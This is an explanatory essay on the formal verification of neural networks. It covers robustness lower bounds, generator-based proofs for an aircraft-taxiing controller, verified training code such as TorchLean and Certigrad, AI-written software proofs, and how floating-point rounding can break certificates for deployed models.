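A network's certified radius is its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its output can change. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that if a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions closely enough, L must be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping L constant therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas fitting the examples alone takes about n.

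The argument starts with a single function with small L and n examples whose correct outputs are random, either +1 or −1. By concentration of measure, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so at least one of the two outputs is extremely rare. The chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

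The law assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large, the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, and the labels are partly random. It applies when the training error falls below the level of this randomness, which means the network has memorised some of it. If training stops before that point, the law does not apply.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to ImageNet, though they call this highly speculative. ImageNet has 14 million images of roughly 200,000 values each, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. If this effective dimension is a hundred times smaller than the number of values, a robust network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to around 560 million. LipNeXt, with up to two billion parameters, falls between these two requirements.

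The assumption about the inputs matters just as much. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded region, and the factor d disappears from the limit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies an intermediate assumption, under which large deviations are more common than for Gaussian data. The original law still holds there if the network's complexity, roughly its number of parameters times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Only a weaker limit applies to larger networks. The last column below applies each version to 14 million images with an effective dimension of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

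| Assumption about the inputs | L is at least of order | Parameters needed for constant L | ImageNet example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | nd | 28 billion |
| Intermediate, large networks | n√d/p | n√d | 630 million |
| Any bounded distribution | √(n/p) | n | 14 million |

These are minimum requirements, and meeting them doesn't make a network robust. Peter cites work showing that one simple type of model, random features, stays fragile however many parameters it has. A parameter count can't be evidence for or against a robustness claim until someone establishes which premise photographs satisfy and what their effective dimension is.

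### Noise models with fewer dimensions

Most real disturbances have far fewer degrees of freedom than the image has pixels. Brightening every value by 0.1 changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 38.8, as much as the random noise above, but one number, the amount of brightening, describes every such change. A verifier can take that number as its only input and divide its range into thousands of pieces. Ghalan and colleagues model fog this way, using a blending weight.

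Rotation also has one parameter, the angle. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel image by one degree moves the middle of each side by about two pixels. Pixels that a sharp edge crosses can change from black to white. An L-infinity set would need an ε of 1 to include that change, and would then include every possible image. But pixel values depend on the angle in a complicated way. If the verifier reduces that dependence to a separate range for each pixel, it again allows impossible images, as in the MetaRoom benchmark.

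A proof about one transformation doesn't carry over to another. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on noisy images was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary classifier, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier in fog (54.0% against 60.0%) and at altered contrast (39.0% against 45.2%). The developer therefore has to name each disturbance that the proof should cover, including combinations, and each one adds parameters.

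A physical model of the sensor can combine many effects. For rain, it might specify the position and radius of each of 50 drops on the lens and calculate how they bend the light. That would take 150 parameters instead of 150,528 pixel values, and engineers could measure the number and size of real drops. The verifier would still need a formula that turns drops and a scene into an image.

An exact geometric formula for mapping a system's state to its camera image often doesn't exist for complicated real scenes, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) note in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They therefore trained a network to generate the images, which led to the aircraft-taxiing benchmark.

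The aircraft, a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing, moves at 5 metres per second. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula then sets the steering. The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images, all taken along the same 200-metre stretch of runway. Its two latent variables, internal settings that ranged from −1 to 1 in training, are meant to capture differences along the runway, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

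The combined network has only four inputs (position, heading error and the two latent variables), so a verifier can divide the range of input values into small pieces and cover them all. Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the steps that considerably simplified the problem. The original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 values) were reduced to the grey images of 8 by 16 pixels (128 values) that the controller receives. A smaller network that imitated the original generator's output then replaced it.

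The competition benchmark narrows the set of images further. According to Ladner and colleagues, its latent variables run only from −0.8 to 0.8. The generator was trained on values spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the benchmark leaves out 36% of the latent settings for any given position and heading. Its specifications also cover a different property, which is whether the controller stays close to a linear approximation of itself.

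The guarantee covers only images that the generator can make. The generator takes just four numbers as input, so its images form a very thin set within the 128-dimensional space of possible images, and almost no camera image belongs to that set exactly. The proof covers rain only if the generator produces images that look like rain. A poor generator can make the proof easier, because a controller has fewer ways to fail on less varied images. One of the simplified generators that Katz, Corso and colleagues tried showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that it produced too little variety. A reviewer should therefore not accept the proof without evidence about the generator.

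### Measuring and auditing the bound

Katz, Corso and colleagues propose using a verifier to find how far each training image is from the closest image that the generator can make for the same position and heading. The distribution of these distances shows how well the generator covers the data. An auditor should use new images instead, because a generator may fit its training images unusually well. If 99% of new images lay within a distance r of a generated one, the developer could try to prove the property for everything within r of a generated image. The proof would then cover that 99%, but the verifier would have to handle all 128 pixel values again.

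Measuring noise under other noise models requires a reference. An auditor can check the position sensor against a more accurate instrument, but a photograph taken in rain has no rain-free counterpart of the same scene at the same moment. A fixed camera could photograph a scene before and during rain, but the light would also change. A simulator can produce exactly matched images with and without rain, but only simulated rain.

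The sample also has to be large and varied. As with clean test runs, it takes about 2,995 independent recordings without an exception to show, with 95% confidence, that at most one in a thousand falls outside the bound. Frames from the same storm aren't independent. No number of recordings can bound what an attacker will do, since an attacker can look for whatever the recordings lack. The part of the model that covers attackers has to rest on what they can physically reach and alter.

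The noise model must also specify where in the processing chain it applies. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained classifier was 57% accurate on images with strong Gaussian noise. On the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, accuracy fell to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. If a deployed system compressed its images before classifying them, a bound measured at the sensor would not cover the changes made by compression.

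Auditors can use the isoperimetric inequality to refute some claims with little effort. Suppose a developer reports that, at σ = 0.1, more than half of the noisy images withstand every L2 change up to 0.3. For this to be true, the error rate in that noise must be below Φ(−3), or 0.135%. A few thousand noisy copies can reveal a rate well above this, without any attack or access to the weights. But a low error rate doesn't confirm the claim, and for a distance of 0.6 the rate would have to be below about one in a billion.

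Researchers have also tried to measure how much the data themselves limit robustness. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes methods that estimate how concentrated a dataset is and use that estimate to work out how robust any classifier for it could be. These estimates depend on a finite sample, and Shafahi and colleagues consider it impossible to know the exact distribution of real images.

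A scratched lens, a camera software update or a move to a rainier region can also invalidate a measured bound, even if the network and its proof stay the same. The developer can list such events in the noise model and repeat the measurements after each one, but gradual changes such as wear call for monitoring during use.

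## What does verified or dependently typed machine-learning code prove?

Noise models, certified radii and verifiers all deal with a trained network, but engineers can also prove properties of the program that trains it. Training code is easier to specify than most tasks a network learns, because mathematics already defines matrix multiplication, the gradient and each step of gradient descent. A proof about the code doesn't depend on particular weights, so it still holds after retraining but can't show how the network will behave with any given set of weights.

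### Types that carry shapes

A variable's type determines what kind of value it can hold, and compilers use types to reject mistakes such as multiplying a number by a name. Machine-learning code mostly handles tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape lists its size in each dimension. For example, a batch of 32 colour photographs might have the shape 32 × 3 × 224 × 224.

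In mainstream libraries such as PyTorch, a tensor's type does not include its shape. If a layer receives a tensor of the wrong shape, the program usually fails when it runs that layer, but it may continue and return a wrong result. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found shape errors to be among the most common bugs in deep-learning code.

A dependent type is a type that can contain values, such as the numbers in a shape. TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean, defines tensors with two rules:

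- Tensor(α, scalar) = α
- Tensor(α, dim(n, s)) = Fin(n) → Tensor(α, s)

Here α is a kind of number, such as the real numbers. The first rule defines a tensor with no dimensions as a single number. The second defines a tensor with n slices as a function that takes a slice's position and returns that slice, a tensor of shape s. The position has type Fin(n), whose only values are 0 to n − 1, so no program can read position n.

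A layer that turns 4 numbers into 8 accepts only tensors of length 4 and returns only tensors of length 8. If an engineer connects it to a layer that takes 7 numbers, the types don't match and Lean rejects the program before it runs.

A program can be wrong even when all its tensor shapes match. Transposing a square weight matrix changes what the layer computes but not its type. Or suppose a program scores 10 images for 10 labels in a 10 × 10 grid, then adds 10 constants, one for each label. It could add them along the rows or down the columns, and the result would have the same shape either way. PyTorch sets the direction by convention. TorchLean requires the programmer to write it out, so a reviewer can see it, but the programmer can still choose the wrong one.

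### From shapes to generalisation

Proofs about training code can establish much more than that tensor shapes match. The table lists properties in order, from the furthest from a trained network's behaviour to the closest.

| What the proof establishes | An error it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes fit | A layer expects 7 numbers and receives 8 | The layer computes the wrong function |
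| Gradients are correct | The program leaves out part of a derivative | The loss function measures the wrong thing |
| The optimiser follows its definition | An update has the wrong sign | Training settles on poor weights |
| The compiled graph computes what the source code computes | A conversion drops part of the network | The source code is wrong |
| A generalisation bound holds | The average error on similar new data is above the bound | The data in use differ, or the labels are wrong |

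A small example shows how a program can pass the first four checks and still produce a useless network. The program trains a smoke alarm with one sensor, whose output is N = wx for a reading x and a weight w. The alarm sounds when N is at least 5. The training data are readings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, each labelled with the true smoke level, which equals the reading. The program minimises the average squared error, whose gradient is 60w − 60. Gradient descent therefore ends at w = 1, and the alarm sounds at readings of 5 or more, as it should.

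Now suppose someone mislabels the last reading as 0 instead of 8. The gradient becomes 60w − 28. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.01, the program calculates weights of 0.28, 0.392 and 0.437 and settles at 0.467. The shapes fit, the gradients are right and every step follows the definition of gradient descent. But the alarm now sounds only at readings of 10.7 or more, so it never sounds if the sensor's scale ends at 10. A verifier that checked the finished weight would find the fault, because N is only 3.7 at a reading of 8.

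### Certigrad and later formalisations

Selsam, Liang and Dill built Certigrad, an early verified training system, in Lean and described it in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). They wanted to rule out implementation errors, which are hard to notice in machine learning because a network with a faulty gradient may still learn, but less well. Certigrad handles networks that draw random numbers as they run, so each gradient it calculates is an estimate. The main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased, meaning their average equals the true gradient.

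On two processor cores, training with Certigrad reduced the loss at the same rate as training with Google's TensorFlow library, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. Certigrad kept this speed by leaving the matrix arithmetic to an ordinary, unverified library. Selsam, Liang and Dill report that proving correctness added substantially to the work but made it less mentally taxing, because they no longer had to keep in mind how all the pieces fitted together.

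Other researchers have brought networks themselves into proof assistants. George and colleagues mention tools by Brucker and Stell (2023) that import networks into Isabelle and prove their safety or correctness properties. They also cite a library of activation functions and a verified network converter for Coq (now called Rocq). Vehicle works with Agda, which Roy and colleagues used for the rules of VNN-LIB, and can pass a verifier's result to an Agda proof about a larger system. These projects mostly start with a finished network, whereas TorchLean also includes training.

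### One graph for running and proving

Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to another file format and give that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the function the network computes. For example, an exporter that records the operations of a single run misses any branch of the program that the run did not take. The verifier may then prove a property of a network that differs from the one in use.

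TorchLean instead translates a program into one graph, in which each node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. It can evaluate this graph with exact real numbers for proofs, with 32-bit numbers for training, and with intervals for bounds on the output. A bound on a node therefore refers to the same operation that the program ran.

The central theorem is about backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients. Let f be the function that the graph computes, Df(x) the matrix of its derivatives at x, and s a list with one number for each output. The theorem is

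backprop(x, s) = Df(x)ᵀ s.

When the only output is the loss, s is 1 and the right-hand side is the gradient. The theorem covers any graph with matching shapes, provided each operation has a correct derivative rule.

The two-unit network from the section on verifiers shows what could go wrong without it. That network computes y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂), and at (0.5, 0.2) both units are active. The first unit makes y rise at a rate of 1 with each input. The second makes y fall at a rate of 1 with x₁ and rise at a rate of 1 with x₂. Backpropagation adds these rates to get the gradient (0, 2), which is right because y equals 2x₂ near this point. A faulty program that kept only the last unit's rates would return (−1, 1). Small steps along this false gradient would still change y in the intended direction, so an engineer could easily miss the bug.

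When x₁ = x₂, the second unit's input is zero, where its graph has a corner and therefore no derivative. TorchLean uses a fixed convention at such points, and the theorem needs extra conditions.

George and colleagues list which parts of the system they have proved and which they take on trust:

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Backpropagation | Proved for exact real numbers, given a correct derivative rule for each operation |
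| Translation from program to graph | Proved for a limited class of programs without the backward pass |
| Interval and linear bounds | Proved for some operations |
| Checking of outside solvers' results | Done by a small Lean program, with a proved core |
| Outside solvers such as α,β-CROWN | Not trusted |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic | Proved to match a rounding model when no result overflows or is undefined |
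| Agreement between that model and real hardware | Assumed |
| Code for graphics processors | Assumed or tested |

The list omits TorchLean's seven optimisers, which include plain gradient descent and Adam, the usual choice for large networks. The proofs also apply mainly to the mathematical graph, while fast training relies on the unproved code for graphics processors.

### TorchLean's results

George and colleagues tested their checker on a classifier of handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in every input value. Each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average. However, the classifier is linear, with one layer and no ReLU units. Changing each input value by at most ε can narrow the gap between two labels' scores by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences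 between their weights, so each certificate takes only simple arithmetic.

Networks with hidden layers were harder to verify. On 30 properties of MNIST networks, in the style of the verification competition, plain interval bounds in Lean proved none and linear relaxation proved 6. An outside solver that also optimises the relaxation reported 13 on both a CPU and a GPU. The Lean checker had not replayed those 13 results, so they were not verified to the same standard as the 6.

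Even the 6 are weaker than Lean theorems. The checker ran in the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, cannot be used to prove things about. A Python script had also converted the networks and properties into the checker's input format. A regulator told that a network is "verified in Lean" should therefore ask whether the kernel checked a proof or a program written in Lean ran a numerical check.

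Exact control over arithmetic can make computation much slower. In another experiment, George and colleagues searched for a neural controller that keeps a system stable, partly by looking for states in which a stability condition fails. With the same starting weights, the second stage of the search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long, because TorchLean simulated every 32-bit operation in Lean instead of using the processor's own arithmetic. This slows the design of the controller but not its decisions in use.

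### Verified generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data its developers have seen. Such a bound is the closest a proof about learning comes to describing how a model behaves, but it concerns average performance across inputs and usually holds only with high probability.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers a very simple learner. A decision stump compares one number with a threshold, as a one-sensor smoke alarm does. Suppose the training data are readings with correct labels, "fire" at or above an unknown threshold and "no fire" below it, and the learner takes the lowest reading labelled "fire" as its own threshold. It can err only on readings between the true threshold and its own. Its error rate exceeds p only if all n training readings missed a range that a reading falls in with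 probability p, which has a chance of at most (1 − p)ⁿ, as for a run of clean tests. About 2,995 readings are therefore again enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The proof assumes correct labels, since a single low reading mislabelled "fire" would make the learned threshold far too low.

Larger models need a different argument. For one classifier chosen in advance and n independent examples, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). But training chooses the classifier after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every classifier that training could have chosen. If there are H of them, the bound holds for all at once with probability 1 − δ when

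t = √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The linear digit classifier has 650 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, H is 2²⁰⁸⁰⁰. The standard dataset has 1,797 images, 1,437 of them for training, so t is 2.24 at 95% confidence. This bounds the error rate at 224 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing t to 0.05 would take about 2.9 million training images.

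The 360 test images give a much better bound because they played no part in training, so H is 1. The classifier mislabelled 11 of them, or 3.1%, and t is 0.065. Its true error rate on similar images is therefore at most 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

Bagnall and Stewart proved generalisation bounds in Coq in *Certifying the True Error* (2019). *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) uses a bound based on how well the classifiers can fit random labels, which is a finer measure than how many classifiers there are. Machine-checking such a theorem removes doubt about the derivation, but it doesn't make a loose bound tighter or show that the examples were independent and representative.

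*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses formal methods to calculate the bound itself. The method is based on algorithmic stability, which is how much the result of training changes when one training example changes. A program calculates limits on this change for a given model, training algorithm and dataset. Since stability on one dataset does not bound the error on new data, Elmecker-Plakolm also proves an inequality that connects the two. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods. The largest experiments train a classifier on top of a fixed language model.

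### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs about ordinary software were too expensive for most projects. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, the core of an operating system, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines of C. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

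In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs much less work. Language models produce false statements, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. By spring 2026 there were good examples. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 produced a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

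In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied the approach to 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith, in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), puts the total at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, while Keles writes of a billion lines for the whole project.

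EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. But the property doesn't require the output to be correct, so an image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it.

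The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which run different machine instructions, so they need a separate proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program. The work combines frontier AI models with guidance from human experts. Leip prefers to verify machine code because the proof then does not depend on a bug-free compiler.

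Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. This is a more specific property than the absence of crashes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and describes the target as a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, rather than the whole app or its main library.

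Some correctness properties are short enough for anyone to review. One example, from a presentation by the Lean proof assistant project (2026), is that compressing any data within a size limit into the zlib format and then decompressing it returns the original. This property does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original.

The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified zlib program revealed a buffer overflow, a memory error, in Lean's runtime. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

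### Software around a model and the weights inside it

A deployed model depends on ordinary software to decode images, split text into tokens, check permissions and pass commands to machines. Proofs that take little effort to produce can make this software much more reliable, and even attempting a proof can expose bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. This led to 16 fixes for bugs and timing errors, but finding them did not show that the remaining code was correct.

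Some of these proofs can guarantee limits on behaviour whatever the network's weights are. Suppose a small program receives a steering angle from a network and limits it to 10 degrees in either direction. A proof about that program guarantees that no larger angle reaches the wheels, even after the developer retrains the network, but it does not guarantee that the car steers the right way.

AI-written proofs help much less with verifying a network's weights than with verifying ordinary code. Ordinary code usually works for reasons its programmers had in mind, and the proof states those reasons. Gradient descent doesn't supply such reasons, so even an AI-written verifier such as vibecheck has to split the problem into cases, whose number can grow exponentially.

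The other obstacle is writing the specification. Anthropic and Theorem could require all 123 libraries to exit without crashing, and did not need to define what each library was for. Proving a similar property of a learned function would establish little about whether its outputs are correct, because a program that misreads every stop sign can also exit normally. Cryptographic proofs like those in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) can show which model produced a reply, but not whether the reply is right.

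## Does a proof about the model hold for the deployed program?

A verifier proves a property of a network file, usually assuming exact arithmetic. The deployed program runs different code on a particular processor, which rounds numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap and note that most verification publications assume that a guarantee for the file also holds for the program.

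### From the training framework to the processor

A typical engineer trains a network in PyTorch, exports it to ONNX (the standard file format for exchanging networks), verifies the ONNX file, and then runs either that file or the original model.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX, which can change what the network computes, as largely manual and unverified. TorchLean's shared graph avoids this problem, but only for networks written in TorchLean. Even a correct export leaves some doubt about what the file means, because ONNX defines its operations informally and keeps revising them. In 2024, a working group began writing exact definitions for a safety-related part of ONNX, but Roy and colleagues report that the group has not announced a release date. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore takes the meaning of each operation from whichever ONNX version the network file uses. A verification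 result is ambiguous unless it comes with the ONNX and VNN-LIB version numbers, which people sometimes omit.

The verified file often leaves out preprocessing, the code that resizes an image and rescales its pixel values. Suppose this code divides every pixel value by 0.25, which makes any change in the picture four times larger at the network's input. A proof for changes of up to 8/255 at the network's input would then cover changes of only up to 2/255 in the picture.

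How the computer stores numbers can matter too. PyTorch normally uses 32 bits per number, and some accelerators use 16 or 8. At the readings (4.5, 0.5), the smoke alarm's N is 4.54 and the certified radius is 0.318. The readings (4.7, 0.3), where N is 4.85, are 0.283 away, so the certificate guarantees that they don't set off the alarm. But in one common 8-bit format, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 0.5 apart. A program that stored N in this format would round 4.85 up to 5, and the alarm would sound. In 32 bits, neighbouring values in this range are about half a millionth apart, so the certificate still holds.

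### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 therefore rounds the result back to 16,777,216, and the sum of three numbers depends on the order:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. With 64 bits both orders give 1, but the same problem appears at 2⁵³.

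Networks rarely add numbers this far apart in size, but one unit may add thousands of products, and the small rounding errors depend on the order of addition. An ONNX file does not specify that order. A graphics processor calculates parts of a long sum in parallel and may combine them differently from one run to the next. Software libraries also use different algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload, and some merge neighbouring layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which accuracy differed by 2.9% when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms.

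Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can fall. At 15 it returns 0.9375, but at 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994. The computer rounds the denominator up, so the denominator grows by a third more than the numerator and the fraction shrinks.

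### Theoretical and practical soundness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make a running program violate a property that a verifier has proved. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on classifiers of digits and small photographs. They looked for images at which MIPVerify proved robustness by a tiny margin, then searched the perturbation set of each for an image that the running program labelled differently. They found such images for five ways of calculating a convolution in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each way had its own pattern of errors, so each needed a separate search.

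The verifier's own rounding might have explained some of these failures. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can handle its own rounding perfectly and still be wrong about the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the machine might compute.

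A verifier can be theoretically sound, meaning that its limits contain the exact answer, and still exclude the result the machine returns. For example, the exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1, but a machine that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point returns 0 because it rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. If a 32-bit verifier cancels the two large numbers first, it never has to round, so its lower and upper limits are both 1 and exclude the machine's result. If it follows the machine's order, it reaches 16,777,217, which it cannot represent, and widens its limits to 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. After the subtraction the limits are 0 and 2, which contain both the exact answer and the machine's.

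Szász and colleagues proved that neither interval bounds nor the linear bounds used by tools such as CROWN are practically sound in general when the order of operations is unknown or varies. They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on networks designed to behave differently on different platforms. All eight missed violations that appeared when the network ran at a different precision from the verifier, so none was practically sound.

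These networks were built to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail. Murray provides some evidence on that from a test of a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which is itself formally verified and calculates Lipschitz certificates in exact fractions. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none for the test images.

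When Murray instead chose weights that magnify rounding errors, the certifier issued false certificates at the normal radii for at least 24 test digits and 370 colour photographs (7.9% of the photographs it had certified). The networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding may therefore be a minor concern for a regulator who trusts the developer, but a serious one if the developer has a reason to submit a misleading network.

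### Leaving room for rounding

A Lipschitz certificate requires the margin m to exceed Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Using a larger L would not account for rounding, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray instead calculates a separate limit E on the effect of rounding anywhere within distance ε, and requires

m > Lε + E.

For the smoke alarm at (4.5, 0.5), m is 0.457 and Lε is 0.431 when ε is 0.3, which leaves 0.026 for rounding error. Errors in 32-bit arithmetic are far smaller, but the 8-bit format can be off by 0.25, so the stricter test would reject the certificate for that format.

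The table gives the share of test images that Murray's method both certified and found correctly labelled. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to tighten E.

| Classifier | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit, worst-case E | 32-bit, measured E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 character classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
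| EMNIST, 47 character classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the radius than the EMNIST inputs. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture.

By comparison, ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of these five classifiers with its 32-bit analysis. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified anything. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that calculates the certificates is unverified. The theory also assumes standard rounding and does not cover merged operations or hardware-specific routines.

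Another fix is to verify the program's code directly, with tools that model each floating-point operation. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the pieces and an incorrect one for 3%. They usually couldn't handle more than one layer at a time.

Developers can also make the machine more predictable. Szász and colleagues note that bounds are practically sound if they follow the machine's exact order, precision and rounding, and if these never vary. *TAO* (2025) mentions a tool, FPRev, that works out the order in which a given system adds numbers, and libraries that make results reproducible but run noticeably slower and take more engineering work. Networks that calculate with integers avoid the problem of order, because integer addition gives the same result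 in any order as long as the numbers stay in range. But they need different verification methods from those in α,β-CROWN.

### Certificates that a simple program can check

A verifier that allows for the network's rounding can still have bugs. Researchers can try to verify the verifier, but it is a large program. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* covers only the part of VeRAPAk that divides up the input set. The proof uses real numbers, while the running code is in Python and uses floating-point numbers, and only fuzz testing checks that the two agree.

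A proof certificate lets someone check one result without trusting the verifier. For networks with ReLU units, the certificate can rest on the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities. Take the two-unit network from the section on verifiers, with the property that y always exceeds 0.15. When the second unit is active, y equals 2x₂, and x₂ is at least 0.1. A counterexample would have to satisfy two inequalities:

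- 2x₂ ≤ 0.15
- −x₂ ≤ −0.1

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false, so there is no counterexample in this case. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what a checker has to confirm: no multiplier is negative, the combined left side is zero, and the combined right side is negative. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

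When the second unit is inactive, y equals x₁ + x₂. A counterexample would need x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.15, but x₁ is at least 0.2 and x₂ is at least 0.1. Adding these three inequalities with multipliers of 1 gives 0 ≤ −0.15, which is impossible. The complete certificate is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split a unit, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The verifier may need a long search to find the tree, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the branches cover every case.

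The verifier Marabou can produce such certificates, but its own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents another checker, written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. This checker calculates exactly, and they proved that it never accepts a certificate for a query that has a counterexample.

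Desmartin and colleagues ran the new checker on 456 certificates for two small networks, one with 137 ReLU units that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot, and it accepted them all. Marabou took 5 to 6 seconds per query on average. The new checker took about 25 seconds per certificate, while the C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds. They attribute part of the slowness to the new checker's data structures, which they could replace.

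Even a verified checker confirms only that the exact mathematical network satisfies the query. It does not detect a faulty export, a mistake in the specification or rounding in the deployed program.

### Answers near a boundary

Even checking a counterexample, which takes only one run of the network, can give different verdicts in different programs when the output is close to the limit in the specification. The verification competition changed its rules in 2026 for this reason.

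Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this relaxed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed version.

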